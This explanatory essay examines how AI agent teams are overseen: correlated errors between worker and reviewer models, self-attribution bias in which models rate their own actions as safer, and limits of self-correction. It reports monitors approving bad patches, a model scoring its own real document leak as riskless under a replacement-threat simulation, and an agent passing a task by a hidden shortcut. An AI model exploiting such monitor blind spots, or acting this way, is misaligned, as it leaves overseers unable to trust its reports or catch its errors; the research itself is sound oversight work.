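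Google allows exceptions to the bar on commanders doing the work themselves. The commander holds every role they have not delegated, so an engineer who responds alone does everything. Google's *Incident Response*, from the companion workbook, also allows a commander to lead the repair after handing command to someone else. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, is stricter. Its *Incident Commander* tells commanders not to make any repairs, check graphs or investigate logs, and to delegate all of these tasks.

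The workbook describes a real outage in which the commander was slow to step back. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software across groups of machines. Zara, the engineer on call, became commander by default and spent more than an hour troubleshooting with her colleagues. Google's review found that the first responders had investigated separately without coordinating. More than two hours after the first alert, Zara handed command to Il-Seong, who had more experience. He put her in charge of operations and had a colleague call in experts from other teams. One of them helped find a plausible cause within the hour, but the outage did not end until after midday.

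This doesn't show how much freeing the commander helped, because Il-Seong was more experienced and the extra experts might have found the fault under any commander. Google says its approach to incidents has reduced average recovery time, but gives no figures. The rule is based more on long practice and sensible reasoning than on measurement.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

A plane crash near Miami shows what can happen when a whole team, including its supervisor, becomes absorbed in one repair. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events almost second by second.

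On the night of 29 December 1972, Flight 401 was preparing to land when the green light that would have confirmed the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's cover. It jammed when he tried to put it back, and he and the captain both worked on it. The captain sent the third crew member below the flight deck to look at the wheel.

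The plane began to descend. A half-second chime signaled that it had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude, but no one in the cockpit mentioned it. A minute later, an air traffic controller noticed a reading of 900 feet on his display and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew replied that they wanted to turn back. About 20 seconds later, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," and within seconds the plane hit the ground. The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two survivors died later.

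The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, because the problem with the light had distracted them. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, places more emphasis on the captain's failure to divide the duties. It also reports that the nose wheel had been down and locked all along, and that the light's two bulbs had burned out.

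Investigators never established why the plane descended. According to the FAA, they considered that the captain may have pushed against the control wheel as he turned to speak to the third crew member, which would have switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. If so, the supervisor accidentally changed the system while no one was assigned to watch it.

The captain could safely have done some of the work himself. The FAA suggests that he could have flown the plane while the first officer dealt with the light and the third crew member inspected the wheel. His mistake was to assign nobody to watch the instruments. Similarly, a coordinating agent that has to repair the payment code could first assign another agent to answer the refund worker.

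Before the accident, the controller could see the plane's altitude reading, but his equipment often showed false altitudes for a moment, and no rule required him to warn the crew. He asked the crew a general question, and their answer didn't mention altitude. An outside observer is a poor substitute for an assigned monitor if the observer doesn't trust the data or has no duty to act on it.

### A context instead of a gaze

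An agent differs from a pilot or a doctor in ways that weaken the comparison. The coordinator doesn't have to be looking when the refund worker sends a message, because the message enters its context as text and stays there. The chime on Flight 401 was over in half a second. A hospital also can't copy its senior doctor, but the shop can start another copy of the coordinator to watch the team while the first one writes code.

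Agents have two other limits that could cause similar lapses. One is that an agent runs its steps one at a time, and new messages usually reach the model between steps. If the coordinator starts a ten-minute test and the software waits for the result, the refund worker's question waits too. A coordinator that only coordinates has fewer long steps like this.

The other limit is the size of the context. Editing code fills it with files, error messages and test results, so the manager's request and the workers' messages become a smaller share of what the model works from. When the context is full, the software must shorten or remove older material, and a summary might omit details such as the manager's remark about deliberate repeat purchases. A coordinator that delegates the editing receives a short report instead, so its context fills more slowly.

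These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence from hospitals and cockpits cannot establish how much they matter for language models. Researchers could test this directly by following the design that Kern and colleagues used. They would give the same agent team similar jobs, sometimes with a lead that can edit files and sometimes with one that cannot, and count late replies and missed clashes. The jobs would need to vary in length, because a context takes time to fill, so a short job might show no effect.

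Attention is therefore the least certain loss in the table. The others follow more directly from who did the work.

### What a human overseer can see

When the coordinator no longer checks the work, more depends on the people who oversee the system. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a chance to intervene is of little use unless the person also understands the system, can observe what it is doing and has real control over it. Their report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks properly.

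In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

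The manager in the second run of the payment fix has the same difficulty. The double charges have stopped, so the result looks right. To discover that the software now also rejects genuine orders, the manager would have to read the code or wait for customers to complain.

Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

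That log came from a team with separate roles, so dividing the work does not by itself produce a readable record. It may lengthen the record, since agents that share a job have to write to one another. The handoff helps because it gives the overseer a few documents to compare. In the first run, the manager could check whether the assignment and the worker's report both mentioned deliberate repeat purchases. In the second run, the only short document was the coordinator's summary of its own work. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanations of what it did are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

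The fieldwork included no comparison of teams before and after a coordinator took over the work, so it can't show how much harder oversight becomes as a result. It does show that people struggle to oversee agents even when the agents work as their designers intended.

Passi and Singh also worry about who takes the blame. They borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is better placed to absorb blame for a failure than to prevent it. The shop's manager could easily become one. The task list names a worker that didn't write the final code, and the coordinator, which wrote it, has no job to lose. If customers complain about rejected orders, the shop will probably blame the manager, who accepted the fix based on a short, accurate report that the double charges had stopped.

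## How shared errors reduce the value of a check

A separate reviewer protects the payment fix less if the reviewer tends to miss the mistakes the worker tends to make.

### Bad work that passes

Suppose the worker gets 10% of its jobs wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. Out of 10,000 jobs, the worker gets 1,000 wrong. If the reviewer is equally good on every job, it approves 200 of those, or 2% of all jobs. These rates, like the others in this example, are illustrative.

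Some jobs are harder than others for both the worker and the reviewer. Suppose half the jobs are easy, such as rewording a button. On these, the worker errs 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 4% of errors. The other half are hard, like the double charges, and the rates are 18% and 36%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 900 of the 1,000 errors fall on the hard jobs, where the reviewer is weakest. It misses 324 of those and 4 of the 100 errors on easy jobs, so 3.28% of all jobs are wrong and approved.

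To write this as a formula, let p(x) be the chance that the worker gets job x wrong, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss an error on that job. Then:

share wrong and approved = average p(x) × average m(x) + covariance of p(x) and m(x)

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. On each job here, the worker's rate is 0.08 away from its average and the reviewer's is 0.16 away in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.08 × 0.16 = 0.0128. Adding that to 0.02 gives 0.0328, or 3.28%.

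If the supervisor takes over the work, checks it alone and misses 60% of its own errors, 6% of jobs are wrong but approved. The 60% is an assumption, although experiments have found that models can be lenient towards their own actions.

| Arrangement (10,000 jobs) | Wrong | Caught | Approved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewer, equally good on every job | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Separate reviewer, weak on the worker's hard jobs | 1,000 | 672 | 328 |
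| Supervisor checks its own work | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| No check | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the miss rate is 60%, a more skilled supervisor would have to get fewer than 3.3% of jobs wrong to beat the first arrangement, and fewer than about 5.5% to beat the second. Shared errors therefore weaken the case for a separate reviewer but don't remove it.

Shared errors also weaken the case for adding more reviewers. A second reviewer with the same rates would catch 80% of what the first missed if both were equally good on easy and hard jobs, but only 64% if both were weak on the hard ones.

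The formula assumes that, on any given job, the reviewer's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on what the worker did. If the worker's note persuades the reviewer that the faulty code is right, more bad work will pass than the formula predicts.

### Difficulty as a common cause

The theory comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If two versions each failed once in a thousand uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in a million uses.

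Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why it is too optimistic to assume that separately written versions of a program fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. The chance that two versions both fail is then the square of the average difficulty plus the variance in difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real problem.

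Two coins can illustrate the point. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If a random choice between the two conditions, with equal odds, applies to both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra percentage point comes from the condition they share.

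The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where versions failed twice in 10,000 uses on average and a few inputs were much harder than the rest. A majority vote among five versions made failure about a hundred times less likely, but would have made it more than 100,000 times less likely if the versions had failed independently. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they chose the figures as a plausible example. They also found that on any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. The same would apply to a panel of agents that votes on a change.

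*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the formula for the worker and the reviewer. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the reviewer in the example were strong on the worker's hard jobs and weak on its easy ones, with the same averages, only 0.72% of jobs would be wrong and approved, which is lower than if their errors were independent.

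*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a later review of the theory, found no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. It also warned that a very different method may be a worse one. A reviewer that missed 40% of errors on every job would have no covariance with the worker, yet it would let errors through on 4% of jobs, more than the 3.28% for the better reviewer that shares the worker's weaknesses.

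### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

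The versions were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

The shared faults appeared at both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound mathematics but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at the chosen point. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Checking the second version against the first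 might have caught none of the 37 failures.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove individual slips and leave behind the misconceptions that people share. If the same is true of agents, a worker that tests its code before submitting it will fix many of the errors a reviewer would easily have spotted. The reviewer will then miss a larger share of the remaining errors than it has missed among ordinary mistakes.

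Running several versions still made failures much rarer. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.004%. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the versions came from a casual classroom exercise with poor testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their later study found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

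In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed together. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in their own experiment looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of their critics, John Kelly, had worked on. That study used a process close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

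Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, because a voting system fails when its programs fail together, whatever the faults look like. But their experiment covers only one small program. They concluded that engineers should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, not that the method is useless.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Because of its cost, N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and people have started experimenting with them again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The old question of whether different versions fail independently now applies to models as well as programmers.

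Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

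Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Buying the reviewer from another company may therefore add less variety than the shop expects. In an extreme case, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

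One test used a model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of model similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that models are similar. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Independent models score 0, and identical, fully confident models score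 1.

Nine models then marked other models' written answers right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as accuracy rose.

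These results are correlations, and they come from models that are now out of date. If the trend has continued, today's models may share even more of their mistakes.

### Hard questions or similar models

Two models may make the same mistakes because they resemble each other or because some questions are hard for any model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, this time allowing for question difficulty. It gave each answer option its own difficulty, so when most models chose the same wrong answer, it counted that as a feature of the question. Most of the unexplained similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

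But this method can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them almost disappeared, because any question they all missed counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain it.

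The covariance includes every reason why the worker and the reviewer do badly on the same jobs, so the cause makes no difference to the share of bad work that passes. The cause does affect what the shop should do. If the two models share a quirk of training, a different model may catch the error. If the job is hard for every model, the shop may need to make it easier to check, for instance by giving the reviewer a test that reproduces the double charge.

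AI models also share mistakes outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because unexpected events surprise everyone, but that applies to people too.

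### From a wrong answer to a missed bug

The 60% figure from HELM covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of a worker's errors that a reviewer would miss. Suppose the worker gets 100 questions wrong, and a reviewer that answers them itself gets 50 of the same questions wrong. If the reviewer picks the worker's answer on 60% of those 50, it approves 30 of the worker's 100 wrong answers, a miss rate of 30%.

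The leaderboards may also overstate how many mistakes models share. When a question has only three wrong options, two models that both get it wrong will sometimes pick the same one by chance. Some answers marked wrong may also not be mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, but traced some of the agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test.

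Reviewing code also differs from answering a question. A reviewer can run the payment fix and see that it charges a customer twice, even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake when writing the code. Agreement on test questions would then understate the reviewer's ability to catch mistakes.

Two models that would answer a multiple-choice question differently can also let the same error through in a review. A reviewer that would have made the payment software remember each order for a day might still approve the worker's one-minute limit because the code looks tidy and the tests pass. The leaderboard studies are therefore good evidence that errors are not independent, but the shop can't use them to estimate how many bugs its reviewer will miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer by comparing which planted errors different reviewers find, but it does not treat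 the overlap as a test of error correlation.

The shop could measure the effect directly. Littlewood and colleagues thought it would be almost impossible to estimate the difficulty of a particular input for a new project, because that would take many independently written programs. But an agent can attempt the same job 50 times at modest cost. The shop could give every attempt to the reviewer and count how many wrong attempts the reviewer approves for each job. However, it would need a reliable way to tell which attempts were wrong, and that is hardest to find for jobs that both models struggle with.

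## Judging one's own work in the same conversation

A supervisor that takes over the payment fix often checks its work in the same conversation. This check misses any mistake that comes from the model's own misunderstanding. Language models also tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, a tendency researchers call self-attribution bias.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an early report of the bias, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The fullest evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

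### One patch in three formats

A conversation with a language model consists of turns. User turns contain what a person or the surrounding software sends, and assistant turns contain what the model writes. The model receives all the turns as one text, with markers that show whose each one is.

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate work on a ten-point scale in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes the payment fix and rates it in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the model writes the fix in one turn, and the user then asks for the rating in a new message. In the baseline format, the fix appears in a user message in a fresh context, and nothing in the layout suggests the model wrote it.

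The fix is the same in all three formats, so a preference for code in the model's own style would affect each rating equally and can't explain a difference between them. This separates self-attribution bias from self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from another source.

The experiments also varied who had produced the work. In on-policy tests, the model rated its own output. In off-policy tests, it rated a fixed example from another model or a person, which the researchers could present as the model's own by inserting it into an assistant turn.

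There were four main datasets, two on coding and two on the use of tools:

- **Code correctness.** Models wrote patches (sets of code changes) for real bug reports and rated them. The software's own tests decided which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that an older Llama model had failed, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.
- **Code risk.** The researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction.
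- **Computer use.** Models rated the risk of fixed actions in 200 scenarios, many involving phishing or scam emails.
- **Leaks by email.** An AI assistant in a simulated company, under threat of replacement, could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Higher marks for bad patches

For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

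The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that a model rating its patch in the same reply ranked a good and a bad patch in the wrong order about 11 times in 100, compared with once in 100 in a fresh context. The monitor is Claude Sonnet 4 in the paper's text, but the chart's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

The AUROC fell because the bias raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones. If every rating had risen by two points, the ranking would have stayed the same, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher rating for approval. But changing the required rating can't separate correct and incorrect patches that now have the same rating.

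In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. Khullar and colleagues do not say which model this figure refers to. The practical effect depends on the starting rate, because a rise from 2% to 10% would matter much less than one from 15% to 75%.

In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real leak of documents a risk score of 9 or 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. A release gate acts on one case at a time, so even rare reversals could do more harm than a small shift in the average score.

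Every model showed the bias in some settings, but no model is reported to have shown it in all of them.

### Saying who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also gave models an insecure patch to rate in a fresh context, telling them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average scores were typically within half a point of one another across the three conditions. Ratings changed much more when a model judged a patch in the same conversation where it had apparently written it.

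This makes the bias easy to overlook. A developer testing whether a model favours its own work might paste in some code, add "you wrote this", and see almost no effect. The same developer might then have the coordinating agent finish the payment fix and ask it in a follow-up whether the fix is safe to release. The developer is now using the previous-turn format, even without mentioning authorship.

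Follow-up questions also take little extra computation, because the software can reuse much of the processing already done on the conversation. In a fresh context, the model has to start again.

### Why fixed examples hide the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a stored collection of good and bad examples, which people can label once and reuse for every new model. But the examples usually come from other models or from people, so the test is off-policy.

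In the code-correctness setting, a monitor rating another model's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, as good as in a fresh context. It did worse only when it rated its own patches. Suppose the shop tests its coordinating agent on 500 old patches, finds that almost no bad patch scores above 7, and sets the gate to approve anything rated 8 or more. When the agent rates its own new code, some of its bad patches will score 8, and the shop will have had no warning of this from the test.

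To avoid this, the shop would have to collect patches the agent has just written, ask it to rate them in the same conversation, and find out separately which ones work. This takes more effort, and the shop must repeat it whenever it changes the model.

The gap between formats was largest when a model judged its own patches. This also helps rule out the explanation that the wording of the fresh-context request makes any reviewer stricter, because the gap would then be just as large for other models' patches.

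The contrast between a model's own work and others' work was weaker outside coding. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, presenting the actions as the models' own changed their risk ratings, even though the models had not chosen those actions. A simpler test also used fixed examples, this time essays about ethical dilemmas, and seven of the ten models were on average harsher on an essay presented as their own. A test on fixed examples can therefore miss the bias, detect it, or even show the opposite pattern.

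The finding also affects "confessions", a technique in which a model reports its own misconduct after finishing a task. In the comments on *Self-Attribution Bias*, a post by the same researchers, someone working on confessions said they used the previous-turn format and accepted, after seeing the results, that models judge themselves more leniently in it. Confessions may still be worth collecting because an admission of fault is useful, but a report that nothing went wrong deserves less trust.

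### More reasoning, and what the experiments leave out

Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 was allowed in the code-risk setting and found no consistent reduction in the bias, though in some cases it weakened as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that long reasoning makes the interaction less like the one that produced the action.

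The datasets and prompts were simple, and the experiments did not cover long agent runs. After hours of work, a coordinating agent's context might be full of its own decisions, which could strengthen the bias. The software might also have replaced the early conversation with a summary, which could weaken it. The models rarely took extremely harmful actions unless they were set up to, so there was little chance to see how they would judge such an action. Companies have since released stronger models, and the size of the bias in those is uncertain.

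### Self-correction without outside help

Doubts about self-checking go back to the first widely used chatbots. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to solve a problem, review their answer, and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, one round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

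Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the fact that the studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model never reviewed a right answer, so it couldn't change one to a wrong answer. Under this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%.

These models abandoned correct answers, whereas the later models in Khullar and colleagues' experiments approved bad work, which seems to be the opposite fault. The wording of the request may account for some of this difference. One of the prompts told the model to "report any serious problems you find", which encourages it to find some. Both results would follow if a model can't reliably tell whether its own work is right, because its verdict would then depend heavily on how someone asks.

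The 2023 result describes models long out of date, and later work has narrowed the claim. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that its value without such feedback depends on the task. Developers have also begun to train models to correct themselves, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods that use reinforcement learning or similar training signals.

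### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know the right answer or because it never reconsiders. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 = 3. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently knows the right answer.

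Tsui defined the blind spot as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is the model's own, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's was lower, at 41.4%, but on the easiest questions Claude still reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and only 42.7% when the error was in its own reply.

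Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and for some it was negative, meaning they corrected themselves slightly more often than they corrected the user. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In four common datasets for training ordinary chatbots, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often begin a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

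The success of "Wait" suggests that much of the blind spot comes from the model not being prompted to look again. When a user states that 1 + 1 = 3, the model has to respond to the claim, but when the same claim ends its own reply, it can just stop. A reviewing agent is explicitly asked to check the work, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates how much it would miss because of this blind spot.

This also helps explain why reasoning models did well in Tsui's test, while extra reasoning did not reliably help in Khullar and colleagues'. Tsui measured whether a model could recover while still working on an answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on finished work. A model could learn to backtrack during a calculation and still grade the result too generously.

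Tsui's main figures come from inserted errors. He also collected errors that small models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he showed these to the same models in a user message, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, though they may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest. *Cross-Context Review*, a 2026 proposal to review work in a separate session, cites the blind spot as one of its reasons. These figures suggest that moving the work to a new conversation would leave most such errors in place.

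### Commitment, training or recognition

Researchers have suggested several causes for the leniency, and the evidence for each comes mostly from different experiments.

A model may commit to an answer once it has given it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when that answer was hidden. The effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model.

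That result seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters, but the two experiments changed the label in different situations. Khullar and colleagues added "you wrote this" to a patch in a fresh context, and no bias appeared. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that an answer was not its own when it would otherwise have looked like it was, and the bias went away. A label may be able to remove the impression of authorship but not create it.

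Khullar and colleagues' comparison of on-policy and off-policy ratings needs care. According to an appendix to their paper, a model rating another model's output was told which model had produced it. The main text instead describes inserting such output into the assistant turn as if it were the rating model's own. If the appendix is right, the label may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of ratings.

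Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, it changed its confidence about two and a half times as much as the stated accuracy of the opposing advice justified. A model like this could defend its work when asked for a score and give in when told to look for problems, which fits both Khullar's and Huang's results.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how earlier answers affect later ones in 22 open models. He inserted a "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. Most of the influence passed through a single pattern of internal activity, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. The direction of the effect varied, however. In one model, a "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely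 for 12% of question pairs under one set of instructions and 81% under another. A simple tendency to agree with earlier answers doesn't explain this variation.

Khullar and colleagues raise a second possibility, that training teaches models to stay coherent. Tsui's experiment supports a similar idea, since training on examples of self-correction made a model more willing to correct itself. But Armstrong found that earlier answers also influenced three base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants. Assistant training therefore seems to change the effect rather than create it.

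The third possibility is that models recognise their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that each of five assistant models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. A base model showed no such difference. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise reports that trained assistants can identify their own writing and base models cannot. But this recognition is incomplete. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 noticed only 9% to 35% of inserted replies that went against its preferences.

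Recognition would explain why the bias is strongest for a model's own patches, but a model should also recognise its own patch in a fresh context, where Khullar and colleagues found little leniency. In the coding experiments, the bias therefore seems to occur only when the model wrote the text and the text appears in the model's own turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each condition lowered a model's uncertainty, but they did not test whether lower uncertainty leads to more lenient ratings.

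A reader of Khullar and colleagues' post suggested a simpler cause for the bias, that the work might appear twice in the context. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also occurs when the model writes the patch once and rates it immediately in the same turn.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

A program could disguise a model's patch by renaming variables and changing the layout, without altering what the code does. If the disguised patch stayed in the model's own turn and the bias shrank, recognition would be the likely cause. If the bias stayed the same, commitment would be more likely. Researchers would need to confirm that the disguise worked, for instance by checking that the model was no more likely to identify the patch as its own than a patch written by someone else.

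Researchers could test the role of training by repeating the ratings on successive versions of one model. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this for recognition with OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from several training stages. Recognition was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after the first stage of assistant training. If leniency appeared at the same stage, the two would probably be connected. If the base model was already lenient, recognition could not be the only cause of leniency.

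Armstrong's method could test commitment more directly. Researchers could remove the internal pattern that carries a model's earlier answer and see whether the model then rates its own patch as it would in a fresh context. They would have to check for side effects, because removing the pattern also changed some models' answers to questions asked in isolation.

The shop could run the easiest test itself. It would leave the payment fix in the coordinating agent's own turn, tell the agent that another model wrote it, and compare the agent's rating of the fix with one from a fresh context. If the ratings matched across many fixes, telling the agent this might remove much of the bias. But the claim may not work, since the conversation still contains the work that led to the fix.

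## Review by a fresh copy or by a different model

The shop can avoid self-attribution bias by sending the payment fix to a reviewer with a fresh context. If that reviewer runs on the same model as the worker, it may still favor the code because it would have written something similar, or overlook a fault for the same reason the worker did. A model from another company might avoid both problems, but it might also be a worse reviewer.

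### When a model is right to prefer itself

Much of the concern about same-model review comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The paper had models compare summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But an article has no single correct summary, so a model that prefers its own may have written the better one.

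*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, to separate bias from quality. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it over the rival's correct one 86% of the time.

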